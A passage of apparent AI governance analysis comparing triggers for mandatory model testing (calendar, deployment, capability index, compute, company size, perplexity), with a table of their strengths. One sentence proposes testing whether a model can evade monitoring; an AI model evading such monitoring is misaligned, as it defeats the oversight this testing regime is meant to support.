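Larsen and colleagues had accepted much of this criticism two days before Kaplan published it, but they still thought a perplexity limit would do more good than harm. They saw its failure to cover reinforcement learning as a reason to add other limits later. They were more worried that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. If someone stole those methods, or the limit ended, progress could jump.

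Most of these objections matter less for a testing trigger than for a limit. A limit could delay a company's progress by months, while a trigger only requires it to run a round of tests. Under a trigger, the company therefore has less reason to distort its compute figure and no reason to switch from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The omission of reinforcement learning from that figure is the only objection that matters just as much for a trigger.

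Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model. These include a general capability index, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica likewise wants AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring to get as much attention as the usual performance scores.

### The triggers compared

In this table, "cheap" refers to the cost of finding out that a test is due, not the cost of the test itself.

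| Trigger | Detects reasoning gains? | Works before training ends? | Cheap to run? | Checkable by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | yes, after a delay | yes | yes | yes, if the company publishes dates and models |
| Release or internal deployment | yes | no | yes | releases only, without embedded evaluators |
| Capability index | yes, if the gains are broad | only by testing unfinished versions | yes | for models they can use |
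| All compute | poorly at first; better with inference per task | yes | yes | not without an audit |
| Company size | covers the models but sets no test date | yes | yes | mostly, from audited accounts |
| Perplexity | no | yes, before reinforcement learning | yes | not without an audit |
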